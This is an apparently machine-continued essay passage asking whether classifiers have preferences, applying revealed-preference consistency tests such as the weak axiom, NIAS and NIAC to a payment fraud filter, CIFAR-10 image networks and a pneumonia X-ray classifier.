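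When a firm buys a model from a vendor, each makes part of the decision. If a merchant keeps Stripe's default threshold, Stripe chose the number without knowing that merchant's margins. The merchant has some claim to the valuation behind the default if it compared the alternatives before keeping it, but if it never opened the settings page, it decided only to trust Stripe. The course correction that Björkegren and colleagues propose for governments suggests a reasonable test of whether the merchant shares the valuation, namely whether it would keep the threshold after learning what cost ratio it implied.

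Committees cause a different problem. Suppose a shop's fraud team wants a threshold of 0.1 for all orders and its sales team wants 0.4. They agree to use 0.1 for electronics and 0.4 for clothes. These thresholds imply cost ratios of 9 and 1.5, as if the shop considered fraud six times as serious, relative to a lost sale, for electronics as for clothes. Neither team thinks so. Björkegren and colleagues say that their method still works without a single policymaker, and that it then reveals social preferences consistent with the final allocation. In the shop's case, those preferences would accurately describe the compromise but not the preferences of either team.

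In these cases, a defender of the makers' view can say that the filter expresses no preference about the trade-off, or that an organisation can have preferences that none of its members share. The second answer makes the view harder to defend, because if a committee's rule can have a cost ratio that nobody has in mind, a behaviourist will ask why the filter cannot have one too.

### Whether the loss becomes the filter's own utility

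The filter's engineers also trained it to reduce a loss function. The loss is used only in training, so this doesn't show that the filter wants a low loss once it is in use. The filter couldn't calculate the loss at that point, because nobody yet knows whether the payment is fraudulent.

Different losses can also produce the same filter. The logarithmic loss gives a penalty of 2.30 for a fraud scored at 0.1, while squared error, also a common choice, gives 0.81. Both are lowest on average when the score equals the true probability. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training with either would produce the same scores, and no one could tell from the finished filter which loss was supposed to be its utility function.

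The engineers don't want the lowest possible training loss either, because they care about predictions for new payments and the loss is a means to that end. As Karaca explains, a model that fits its training data too closely learns peculiarities that do not recur, so engineers often stop training early.

The same question arises about systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the usual vocabulary makes the mistake easier to make. Researchers call the trained system an "agent" and its feedback a "reward". "Agent" was already in use by 1995, before modern deep learning, so the term is not evidence that today's networks plan or pursue goals. Some AI alignment researchers prefer the term "policy", meaning a mapping from observations to the probabilities of possible outputs. They would call a policy agentic only after discovering that it works by planning towards a goal it represents internally.

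They have a similar objection to "reward", which suggests something the system enjoys and will try to get. In many algorithms, the reward changes the weights so that certain outputs become more likely in certain situations, and "reinforcement" describes this better. A policy trained this way might come to seek reward, but researchers would have to establish that by studying the policy rather than infer it from the name of the training method.

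Others think the training method is better evidence than this suggests. Like Butlin, they stress that reinforcement learning teaches a system to take steps that are rewarded only later, and add that internal goals may help it do so. A practical objection to the new term is that the designers of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through possible moves before choosing one, already use "policy" for one component of the network that guides the search.

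Neither objection supports attributing preferences to the payment filter, whose training corrected one score at a time. Its acceptance rule is a policy in the neutral sense, and the training that reduced the loss ended before the filter screened any real payments.

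## What consistency tests can show about a fixed rule

Consistency of choice is the easiest of the three tests to run, because it needs only a log of decisions, not knowledge of who built the system or how they trained it. People sometimes fail it, but the payment filter, like any fixed rule, cannot fail as long as it handles cases one at a time. We therefore learn nothing about the filter's preferences when it passes.

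### Why single decisions always pass

Any fixed rule for accepting or declining payments maximises some utility function. Each payment can be treated as a menu with two options, "accept this payment" and "decline this payment". If declining always has a utility of 0, and accepting has a utility of 1 for payments the rule accepts and −1 for payments it declines, then the rule's decision has the higher utility in every menu. With three payments there are eight possible rules, from accepting all three to declining all three, and all eight pass the consistency test. A log of decisions made by tossing a coin for each payment also passes.

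The construction works because "accept this payment" appears in only one menu, so no other decision can contradict it. Three pairwise choices among three cities also have eight possible patterns, but each city appears in two menus. Two of the eight patterns are cycles, which no ranking fits.

*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) gives the general form of this argument. In it, a theorist, Alice, wants to convince a journal editor, Bob, that her theory of choice is right. Alice can't change her subjects' answers, but she writes the questionnaire. If her theory requires only complete and transitive preferences, she can ask about any number of pairs without using an option twice, and some ranking will fit whatever the subjects answer. The fact that they all pass should therefore not persuade Bob. The shop's log has the same form as Alice's questionnaire,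 although nobody designed it to be easy to pass.

A log can fail a consistency test if the same menu comes up twice. If we describe payments by their features, a filter violates the weak axiom when it accepts a payment in March and declines one with identical features in April. A fixed rule that depends only on those features never does this, so a failure would mean that somebody had edited the rule or that it used an input missing from our description. An auditor might want to know about either, but neither an edit nor a missing input is a preference.

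People on an internet forum once argued about whether this kind of construction gives a utility function to a thermostat or a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. One participant said it does, because we can rank a machine's possible outputs, given its inputs, so that the actual output always comes first. A critic repeatedly asked to see the thermostat's function, and objected that anyone can assign 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else. The first participant replied that the Pythagorean theorem is a tautology too, and that separating a system's utility function from its beliefs shows which part of it stays fixed when its surroundings change. Another objection was that knowing people's motives helps because it narrows down the many things they might do, whereas a thermostat can do only a few things and its design already shows which.

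The two sides were partly talking about different functions. At one point the defender proposed a function that gives the thermostat positive utility for cooling a room that is too hot or warming one that is too cold, and zero for anything else. This function rules out some behaviour, because a thermostat with its wires reversed would not maximise it. The reversed thermostat would still maximise the critic's function. Functions of that kind also give every deterministic policy the maximum score for goal-directedness.

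### Choosing from a batch

Contradictions become possible if the menus overlap. Suppose the shop runs its filter once an hour on all the payments received. We can treat each batch as a menu and the accepted payments as the filter's choice from it. The same payment could have arrived in many different batches, so we can check whether the filter would treat it consistently across them.

Amartya Sen's conditions for choices of this kind concern what happens when a menu shrinks or grows. Contraction requires that an option chosen from a menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. Expansion requires that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when we combine them. In *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, Tyson (2005) restates Sen's result that choices meet both conditions exactly when they maximise some preference relation that has no cycles. A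 stricter form of expansion requires that if two options are both chosen from a menu, then either both or neither are chosen when more options are added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contraction and this stricter condition together are equivalent to the weak axiom for choosers who can pick several options at once.

The payment filter meets all of these conditions, because a payment's score doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. If the filter accepts a payment scored 0.15 from a batch of a hundred, it will accept it from any other batch. A ranking with two indifference classes fits its choices. Payments scored below 0.2 are in the upper class, the rest are in the lower class, and the filter takes everything in the upper class. (When a batch contains only risky payments, this ranking would select all of them, while the filter selects none. We can repair this by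 adding "accept nothing" to every batch and ranking it between the two classes.)

A rule that accepts payments with even order numbers also passes the consistency test. Any rule that judges each payment on its own will pass, because it accepts the same payments whichever batch they appear in. The test does rule out some other rules. Three payments can form seven different batches, and there are 4,096 ways to decide which payments to accept from each. Only eight of these judge every payment on its own. But an engineer who built a filter to judge each payment on its own knows before running the test that it will pass.

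The indifference classes are also less informative than they look. In ordinary choice theory, a person who selects two options from a menu will receive only one, so selecting both means that either would do. The filter, however, accepts both payments. Its options can instead be treated as sets of accepted payments, with the utility of each set equal to the sum of the utilities of its payments. For payments scored 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35, there are eight possible sets, and the filter picks the one containing the first two. That set is best if the payments' utilities are 5, 1 and −1, but also if they are 1, 5 and −1. The choice therefore doesn't show how the accepted payments compare, or even whether they are tied.

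### Making payments compete

A filter's choices reveal a ranking among acceptable payments only if accepting one means rejecting another. Suppose the shop has one concert ticket left, and its filter accepts only the payment with the lowest score in each batch. When a filter must pick one payment per batch, its picks from overlapping batches can contradict each other. For three payments, there are 24 possible rules for picking one from every pair and one from the full set, and only six pass the consistency test, as with the three cities. The ticket filter passes, and its choices show that it ranks a payment scored 0.01 above one scored 0.19.

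An engineer had to add the instruction to compare scores, so the comparison doesn't reveal a hidden preference in the original filter. The same model could also supply scores to a shop that gave its last ticket to the riskiest buyer it would accept.

A sensible rule can fail a consistency test when there are two tickets. Suppose the filter accepts the two lowest scores in each batch. It accepts a payment scored 0.15 when the only other payment scores 0.05 or 0.10, but declines it when all three arrive together. This violates the expansion condition, because the payment was chosen from each of the smaller batches but not from the two combined. The failure disappears if we treat pairs of buyers as the options, since the filter then picks the best pair.

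A filter can also break the weak axiom if it measures each feature relative to the largest value in the batch. Suppose it divides each payment's amount by the largest amount, divides its number of failed card attempts by the largest number of failed attempts, and adds the results. The shop again has one ticket, which goes to the payment with the lowest score. One day only payments A and B arrive, and on another day they arrive with C.

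| Payment | Amount | Failed attempts | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | 4 | 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50 | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 |
| B | £200 | 1 | 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 1.00 + 0.05 = 1.05 |
| C | £200 | 20 | | 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 |

The filter picks B from the smaller batch and A from the larger one. The first choice requires B to have a higher utility than A, and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function over the three payments can rationalise both. C had no chance of getting the ticket, but its 20 failed attempts made the difference between 4 attempts and 1 small by comparison.

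An observer could make the choices consistent by treating "A in a batch with C" and "A in a batch without C" as different options, as with the diner who switched from salmon to steak. But if every option includes a description of its batch, no option appears in two menus, so every rule passes the consistency test again.

A rule can violate a consistency condition and still rank its options in a fixed order. Suppose a filter accepts every payment that scores no more than the average for its batch. If a batch has payments scored 0.10 and 0.20, the average is 0.15 and the filter accepts only the 0.10 payment. If a payment scored 0.60 joins them, the average rises to 0.30 and the filter accepts both. This violates contraction, because the filter accepts the 0.20 payment from the larger batch but not from the smaller one. Tyson models such choosers with a fixed utility for each option and a standard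 of acceptability that varies with the menu. In his example, four options have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The chooser finds the top three acceptable when all four are available, but only the best one acceptable when the worst is removed. He explains this by supposing that people notice fewer of their own preferences when a menu is more complicated. The filter's standard changes because the batch average changes, but in both cases the violation shows only that the chooser doesn't always maximise its utility function, not that it has none.

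### When the first acceptable payment wins

Payments usually arrive one after another, so a shop with one item left might sell it to the first customer whose payment scores below 0.2, which is a form of Simon's satisficing. If one customer's payment scores 0.19 and another's scores 0.01, whoever pays first gets the item. An observer who ignored the order of payment would see two different choices from the same menu and conclude that the filter was inconsistent.

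Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, treat the ordered list as the menu instead. Their main condition is that deleting an option that was not chosen should leave the choice unchanged. They prove that a rule meets this condition exactly when it picks the best option according to some ranking and breaks ties within each indifference class by always taking the first tied option or always taking the last. A satisficer meets the condition because its ranking has two classes, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and it takes the first satisfactory option or, if there is none, the last option on the list. To apply this to the shop, we can add "keep the item" to the end of every list and count it as unsatisfactory.

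Lists give better evidence about ties than batches do. Rubinstein and Salant prove that the choices from every possible list determine the ranking uniquely. If two payments compete for one item and swapping their order changes the winner, the rule ranks them equally. The sentence "the filter prefers low-risk payments" must therefore mean that it prefers payments below 0.2 to the rest, because it sells to a customer at 0.19 without waiting for a safer one.

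Some rules fail the list test. Suppose the filter lowers its threshold to 0.1 for the rest of the hour after any payment scores above 0.6, in case an attack has started. Payments arrive with scores of 0.65, 0.15 and 0.05, and the third gets the item. If the first had never arrived, the second would have got it. Removing an unsuccessful payment changes which payment gets the item, so no ranking with a fixed tie-breaking rule can fit both decisions.

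That filter has to store whether it has seen a suspicious payment. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, measures a rule's complexity by how much memory of this kind it needs. He models a chooser as an automaton, a simple machine that reads a list one option at a time and moves between a limited number of internal states. A satisficer needs only one state because it has nothing to store before it stops, and Salant proves that every one-state rule is a satisficing rule. A chooser that finds the best option on a list has to store the best one so far, which takes n − 1 states if there are n possible options. If the options are the scores from 0 to 99, always finding the lowest takes 99 states.

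Salant also proves that any rule with fewer states than maximisation is sensitive to order. If a shop uses a filter with almost no memory, some customers will therefore lose out because of when they ordered. People take similar shortcuts. Salant cites a 1981 American Airlines study, which found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53% of the time. If we still accept that travel agents have preferences, sensitivity to order is a poor reason to deny that a filter has them.

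### Restricting the utility function

An observer can also make the test stricter by allowing only certain kinds of utility function. Basu and Echenique give the example of single-peaked preferences, where one point on a scale is best and options get worse in both directions from it. Suppose somebody sets a room to 18 degrees rather than 20, and on another occasion to 24 rather than 22. The two menus share no options, so some ranking fits both choices. But no single-peaked ranking does, because the first choice requires an ideal temperature below 20 and the second requires one above 22.

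The natural restriction for the payment filter is expected utility. We treat accepting a payment as a lottery, as before, and assume that every decline has the same outcome, no sale. Suppose the filter accepts payments with fraud probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 but declines one with a probability of 0.11. A 0.11 chance of fraud is the same as a 40% chance of a 0.05 risk and a 60% chance of a 0.15 risk. If accepting each of those risks is better than no sale, accepting the mixture must be better too, so declining the 0.11 payment is inconsistent with expected utility, whatever the cost ratio.

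The simple two-feature filter could behave like this, because it overestimates the risk when both warning signs are present and declines payments whose true fraud probability is only 0.11. If it also accepts payments whose true probabilities are 0.05 and 0.15, it fails the test. But if we use its own scores as the probabilities, it passes automatically, since it accepts everything that scores below 0.2. The failure would come from a bad estimate of risk and would not show that the filter's preferences were incoherent. (Economists have also developed tests that use data on a classifier's errors.)

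The test also depends on treating all declines as equivalent. A shop may lose more by declining an honest regular customer than by declining a stranger. But if we allow a different utility for each decline, the test can no longer fail, because we can explain the decision at 0.11 by saying that declining that particular payment had an unusually high utility.

### How much a pass is worth

A test's power is the probability that it will catch a chooser who does not fit the theory. To calculate it, economists have to assume how such a chooser would behave. The standard assumption, which goes back to *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987), is that the chooser picks at random. The economist Per Hjertstrand notes that Bronars took this from Gary Becker's 1962 model of irrational consumers, in which every way of spending the whole budget is equally likely.

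We can calculate the same figure for the tests above by assuming that each possible pattern of choices is equally likely.

| Test | Possible patterns | Patterns that pass | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or decline each of three payments | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Pick one payment from each pair of three | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| Pick one from each pair and from all three | 24 | 6 | 75% |
| Accept or decline at ten known levels of risk, with expected utility | 1,024 | 20 | 98% |

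The patterns that pass in the last row accept either everything below some level of risk or everything above it. If we also assume that fraud is worse than a good sale, only 11 patterns pass.

An ordinary test presumes that a consumer is rational until the data contradict it. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) instead presume random behaviour, and conclude that the consumer is approximately rational only if the data give enough evidence against randomness. By that standard, the filter's ordinary log gives no evidence of rationality, because we could shuffle its decisions among the payments and every shuffled log would be as consistent as the original.

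Basu and Echenique measure falsifiability without assuming random choice, using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension from machine learning theory. For a theory of choice, this is the largest number of pairwise questions Alice could choose so that the theory would fit every possible set of answers. It is infinite for complete and transitive preferences, as her questionnaire shows. For the filter, expected utility has a VC dimension of 2 if we know the risks but not the cost ratio. It can fit any pattern of decisions on two payments with different risks, but with three, it cannot fit accepting the safest and the riskiest while declining the one between them.

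Basu and Echenique consider the opposite case, in which an observer knows what each option would yield in each state of the world but not how likely the chooser thinks the states are. Expected utility is easy to falsify in this case too. With ten states, any set of 11 questions has some pattern of answers that would refute it. Choquet expected utility is more flexible because it does not require the chooser's weights for uncertain events to add up as probabilities do. Guaranteeing that some pattern of answers would refute it takes more than 250 questions for ten states and more than 180,000 for 20. In max–min expected utility, a cautious chooser considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. With three or more states, no number of questions guarantees that some pattern of answers would refute this theory.

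A theory that can fit anything also predicts new cases poorly. Basu and Echenique point out that an observer can reliably learn a chooser's preferences from data only if the theory has a finite VC dimension. The function that gives 1 to each accepted payment and −1 to each declined one fits the shop's log perfectly, but it has no value for a payment that hasn't arrived yet. Expected utility, by contrast, predicts that if the filter accepts at risks of 0.05 and 0.15 and declines at 0.25, it will also decline at 0.4.

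Even a demanding test may leave the utility function uncertain. In *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024) warn that one preference that fits the data doesn't show that the true preference is of the same type, because preferences of other types may fit equally well. The decisions at 0.15 and 0.25 are consistent with any cost ratio between 3 and about 5.7.

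The 98% power is also less impressive than it sounds, because it is the power to detect random decisions, and nobody suspects the payment filter of deciding at random. The serious alternative is that the filter compares a score with a threshold and has no preferences. The test has zero power against this alternative, since such a program can make the same decisions as the expected-cost program. The test also cannot support the behaviourist claim that there is no difference between the two programs to detect.

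### Sen's objection

Sen came to think that we can judge whether choices are consistent only by referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) calls the idea of testing consistency without such a reference "essentially confused". In a variant of his apple example, a dinner guest takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. This breaks the weak axiom, but it is consistent with the good manners of not taking the last apple. In another example, a visitor accepts an acquaintance's offer of tea, but would rather go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the longer menu changes what the visitor believes about the acquaintance.

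A shop can have good reasons to want a fraud filter that responds to the menu in this way. Suppose a filter declines every payment of £49.99 in a batch that contains more than twenty of them, because thieves often test stolen cards with identical small orders. Two batches each contain fifteen such payments, one of which is in both, and the filter accepts them all. If we combine the batches, there are 29 such payments, and the filter declines them all, including the shared one. This breaks expansion, but the other payments are evidence of an attack, so the filter is doing what the shop wants. The filter that gave its ticket to A instead of B also broke a consistency condition, probably because of careless programming. We need to know about fraud and the shop's aims to see that only that filter needs repair.

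The objection also applies to rules that pass the tests. A rule that accepts only payments with even order numbers would be disastrous for the shop, yet it meets every batch condition for consistency.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, try to keep the consistency tests while accepting Sen's examples. They list the options a norm forbids on each menu, then require the chooser to pick the best remaining option. For the dinner guest, the norm forbids taking the last apple, and the guest's choices then fit an ordinary preference for apples. Without norms, their theory reduces to the standard one.

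Their method allows any list of forbidden options, though they don't claim that every such list is a desirable norm. An observer could therefore defend a filter by saying that a norm forbids accepting exactly the payments the filter declines, and that the filter is indifferent among the rest. Every rule that accepts at least one payment from each batch would then pass, including the one that gave the ticket to A. To avoid this, the observer has to take the norm from something other than the filter's decisions, such as the shop's written fraud policy.

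## Revealed-preference experiments on image classifiers

Outside standards for judging a filter's decisions include a written fraud policy and the truth about each case, such as whether a payment was fraudulent. A log that records the truth beside each decision shows the classifier's mistakes, and economists have developed tests that use them. They call such records state-dependent stochastic choice data because the records show how often a chooser made each decision in each state of the world.

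Image classifiers are easier to study than classifiers that screen payments, because researchers have large collections of labelled pictures and can compare every decision with the label. Shops rarely have such complete records, since they seldom learn whether a declined payment was honest.

### Switches and cycles

Suppose a shop did learn the truth about 10,000 test payments, and the results were as follows.

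| | Good | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,760 | 40 |
| Declined | 140 | 60 |

The simplest test is whether the shop would gain by declining every payment the filter accepted, or by accepting every payment it declined. If a lost good sale costs 1 and an accepted fraud costs c, the accepted payments cost the shop 40c. Declining them all would cost 9,760, so accepting them is right if c is at most 244. The declined payments cost 140, and accepting them all would cost 60c, so declining them is right if c is at least 2⅓. The filter therefore passes for any c from 2⅓ to 244. The test has to switch each group as a whole because the table doesn't show which of the 200 declined payments looked safest.

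Economists call this condition "no improving action switches", or NIAS. Unlike the batch tests, it can detect the rule that accepts payments with even order numbers. That rule would accept about 4,950 good payments and 50 frauds, and decline about as many of each. It satisfies NIAS only if the cost ratio c is exactly 99. A shop with a cost ratio of 4 would do better to accept the declined payments too.

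Another condition compares what a chooser learned under different incentives. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an experiment by the economists Mark Dean and Nate Neligh. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point was worth a one per cent chance of a cash prize. Participants were right 67% of the time for 5 points and 71% for 40.

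If they had looked as carefully for 5 points as they did for 40, their average score would have risen from 3.35 to 3.55 points. If they had looked only as carefully for 40 points as they did for 5, it would have fallen from 28.4 to 26.8. Exchanging the two levels of care would therefore gain 0.2 points in one task and lose 1.6 in the other. The "no improving attention cycles" (NIAC) condition requires that no such exchange, between two tasks or around a longer loop, increases the total score. Someone who finds careful looking tiring, and makes more effort when more is at stake, will satisfy it.

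A stricter condition rules out even the gain of 0.2. It applies to a chooser with fixed abilities who always makes the best use of them, and who would therefore look just as carefully for 5 points as for a larger reward. In this experiment, the condition requires accuracy to be the same at every reward. Accuracy rose to 75% at the highest reward, and the researchers rejected the condition (p < 0.01).

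### Two hundred networks

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied NIAS and NIAC to 200 neural networks of five well-known designs. They knew of no earlier attempt to analyse deep networks' decisions with economic methods. The networks sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images, into ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each network assigns a probability to every class, and the researchers treated that probability as the chance that the network would choose the class.

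They compared networks in groups of 20 that shared a design and differed in how long they had trained, from 10 passes through the training pictures to 200. They then looked for a utility function for each network, and a cost of learning, that would satisfy both conditions. For network k, the first condition is

Σₓ pₖ(x | a) [uₖ(x, b) − uₖ(x, a)] ≤ 0

where x is the true class, a is the label the network gave, b is any other label, and pₖ(x | a) is how often x was the truth when the network answered a. The second condition compares network k with every other network j:

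Σₐ max_b Σₓ pⱼ(x, a) uₖ(x, b) − cⱼ ≤ Σₐ Σₓ pₖ(x, a) uₖ(x, a) − cₖ

Both sides use network k's utility function. The right side is the utility network k achieves, minus its cost of learning. The left side is the utility it would achieve with the other network's learning, minus the other network's cost of learning.

Some choices of utility and cost satisfy these inequalities whatever the networks do, so passing the test is uninformative by itself. For example, suppose every answer, right or wrong, has a utility of ½ for every network, and every network's cost is 1. The first inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, and the second becomes ½ − 1 ≤ ½ − 1. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy note a similar trivial solution, in which all utilities and costs are zero, and they report the margin by which each group passes.

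The margin is how far all the inequalities could be tightened, adjusted for the size of the utilities. A network that gave every class the same probability for every picture would have a margin of zero. The average margin was about 0.0035 for the two older designs, LeNet and AlexNet, and 0.012 for the other three. When all 20 networks in a group had to share one utility function and could differ only in the weight given to the cost of learning, the average fell to 0.0004.

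Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy conclude that utility maximisation with costly learning is a robust fit. But a positive margin is easy to get when each network may have its own utility function. Suppose two networks are right 60% and 80% of the time. An observer can assign the first a utility of 0.6 for a right answer and a learning cost of 0.18, and the second a utility of 0.8 and a learning cost of 0.32, with a utility near zero for wrong answers. The first network's net utility is then 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.18, but would be only 0.16 with the second's accuracy and learning cost. The second's is 0.32, but would be only 0.30 with the first's accuracy and learning cost.

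The same construction, with utility equal to accuracy and cost equal to half its square, works for any number of networks with different accuracies. The only other requirement is that when a network gives a label, that label is correct more often than any other single label would have been. A positive margin therefore shows little more than that the networks had learned to tell the classes apart, some better than others. The different utilities stand in for different amounts of training; nobody had given the networks different incentives.

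The fitted utilities also vary in ways that are hard to interpret as preferences. Many functions fit, and the researchers chose the one with the fewest substantial entries. For a network design called VGG16, this function gave a correctly labelled truck a utility of 171 and a correctly labelled ship 1.4, which they interpret as giving trucks about 100 times the priority of ships. Under a slightly different schedule for reducing the size of the training steps, trucks got 12 and ships 146. Such a small change in training seems unlikely to have reversed the network's preferences.

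In their most practical result, they predicted how networks would perform when trained on pictures with different amounts of random noise. They fitted utilities to networks trained at 11 noise levels, then interpolated between neighbouring levels to predict the accuracy for each class at the levels in between. The predictions were within 5.9 percentage points of the actual figures. Their claim of more than 94% accuracy refers to this margin, not to the share of individual decisions they predicted correctly.

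On the view that a utility function is justified only if it helps predict behaviour, this is the right kind of evidence, but the predictions need to be compared with those of other methods. The researchers mention interpolating between the networks' weights but dismiss it as intractable because there are hundreds of thousands of weights. A simpler method would average the accuracies measured at the two neighbouring noise levels. If that worked as well, the utilities would add nothing to the forecast.

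### The pneumonia classifier

In their chest X-ray study, Caplin and colleagues used the negative of the loss function as the network's utility, which avoided the problem of utilities that fit too easily.

They used CheXNeXt, a network that detects chest diseases, and trained it to recognise pneumonia in a collection of 112,120 X-rays. They took the collection's labels as the truth. Only 1.27% of the X-rays carried the pneumonia label, and engineers often give such a rare class more weight in the loss function. If the network's score for an X-ray is a, the loss is

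−β log a if the X-ray shows pneumonia, and −(1 − β) log(1 − a) if it does not.

The researchers set β to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, so that an error on an X-ray with pneumonia counted 2⅓, 9 or 99 times as much as an equally large error on one without. The highest weight is close to the one CheXNeXt's developers used in an earlier version. Because training is partly random, the researchers did at least 400 training runs for each weight, which took about 1,800 hours of computing in total. The final score for each X-ray is an average over networks that were not trained on it.

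Unequal weights give the network an incentive to misreport. If the chance of pneumonia is γ, the score that minimises the expected loss is

a = βγ / (1 − β − γ + 2βγ)

When β is 0.5, the best score is γ, the true probability. Otherwise, the formula multiplies the odds of pneumonia by β/(1 − β), so at a belief of 0.5 the best score is β.

| Chance of pneumonia | Best score, β = 0.7 | Best score, β = 0.9 | Best score, β = 0.99 |
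|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0127 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

With the highest weight, an X-ray with only the average risk should therefore score 0.56.

Caplin and colleagues call a network "loss calibrated" if replacing every instance of one score with another would never reduce the loss. This is NIAS with loss in place of utility. To check it, they sorted the X-rays into ten groups by score and compared each group's average score with its actual rate of pneumonia. The results lay close to the curve the formula predicts for each weight. With equal weights, the scores roughly matched the actual rates.

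The formula also works in reverse. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, recovered the probability from a distorted score with

γ = (1 − β)a / (β + (1 − 2β)a)

After correction, a score of 0.9 from a network trained with a weight of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 0.08. The corrected scores closely matched the pneumonia rates.

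This is a success for the model of a chooser that forms beliefs and then minimises its expected loss. The loss function was fixed in advance, so the researchers couldn't adjust it to fit the scores. The experiment also separates belief from incentive, which was not possible from the payment filter's log alone. But it covers only the last step, from what the network has learned to the score it reports. Caplin and colleagues point out that a failing program could pass with one added line of code that replaced bad scores with better ones. They also suspect that averaging many networks helped, since single deep networks tend to be overconfident.

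### Does training find the best network?

The stricter condition tests the common assumption that training picks the best network it could have produced, as judged by the loss function. This is like assuming that a person has fixed abilities. If a network trained with one loss function does better on a second loss function than the network trained with the second, then training with the second missed a better network that was available.

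The researchers converted each network's scores into the best scores for each loss function, then calculated the average loss for every combination of network and loss function. The figures are in hundredths.

| Loss function used for judging | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| Weight 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| Weight 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

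The networks trained at a weight of 0.7 did best in every row. Even at a weight of 0.99, training at 0.7 and converting the scores afterwards would have given a lower loss than training at 0.99. The improvement is only about 0.4%, but the researchers reject the hypothesis that the networks learn optimally within a fixed capacity (p = 0.001).

They then tested a weaker model, in which training acts as if it minimises the loss plus a pseudo-cost of learning. Under this model, training may not select a network that would have done better on a given loss function, because its pseudo-cost is too high.

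Their two-by-two example shows how this model can fail. Suppose that training with loss function 1 produces network 1 and training with loss function 2 produces network 2, with these losses:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss function 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Network 2's loss is 1 lower than network 1's under loss function 1, which already rules out optimal learning within a fixed capacity. Pseudo-costs can explain why training with loss function 1 didn't produce network 2 only if network 2's is at least 1 higher than network 1's. But network 2's loss is only 0.5 lower under loss function 2, so explaining why training with that function did produce it requires a pseudo-cost at most 0.5 higher. No pseudo-costs meet both requirements. Swapping the networks would reduce the total loss from 1.5 to 1, and NIAC forbids such improving cycles. If network 1's loss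 under loss function 2 were 2 instead, any pseudo-cost difference between 1 and 1.5 would work.

The X-ray results narrowly pass this test. When the loss is calculated with a weight of 0.9, the networks trained at 0.7 have a loss 2.529 × 10⁻⁵ lower than the networks trained at 0.9. With a weight of 0.7, the networks trained at 0.9 have a loss 2.548 × 10⁻⁵ higher than those trained at 0.7. Exchanging the networks would therefore raise the total loss by 0.019 × 10⁻⁵, less than a hundredth of either difference.

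Caplin and colleagues resampled the predictions 10,000 times to see how much chance might affect the results. Only 53% of the samples satisfied NIAC, so the data do not reject costly learning, but they do not confirm it either. Because the samples came from averaged predictions, they do not show how much repeating all the training would change the averages.

NIAC requires that no rearrangement of the networks among the loss functions lowers the total loss. Three sets of networks can be matched to three loss functions in six ways, and unless there is a tie, exactly one has the lowest total. If the actual matching passes, the other five therefore fail almost automatically. The researchers cite those failures as evidence of the test's power, but the test would still pass about one time in six if the weights had no effect on learning and the differences were noise.

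### Where the pseudo-costs come from

An earlier version of the study by Caplin and colleagues estimated the pseudo-costs. Only differences between them matter, so the researchers set the pseudo-cost of training with a weight of 0.99 on pneumonia to zero. In units of 0.00001, the pseudo-cost is then between about 4.5 and 9.9 at a weight of 0.9 and between about 7.0 and 12.5 at a weight of 0.7, and the gap between the two must be close to 2.54. The training process seems to incur a higher pseudo-cost to learn when the weight on pneumonia is lower.

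The sizes of the loss functions may explain this. The loss function multiplies a given error on an X-ray without pneumonia by 0.3 at the lowest weight and by 0.01 at the highest, 0.99. Since almost 99% of the X-rays lack pneumonia, learning about most of them reduces the loss much less at the highest weight. In this respect, training at that weight resembles judging coloured balls for 5 points.

A network doesn't get tired, however, so something else must produce the effect. Caplin and colleagues point to code that adjusts the amount of training according to the loss. In their experiment, the program reduced the size of its training steps tenfold whenever the loss on a separate set of X-rays stopped improving, and it used the same loss to determine when to end training early. Engineers can also use the loss to choose other settings. A different loss function may therefore lead to a different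 amount of learning, even though the code specifies no cost of learning.

Multiplying a loss function by 100 could test this explanation. The best network would stay the same, but every improvement would be 100 times larger relative to a fixed pseudo-cost. The costly-learning model therefore predicts at least as much learning as before, and usually more. If the amount of learning stayed the same across a wide range of such changes, the idea of a fixed pseudo-cost would be less useful.

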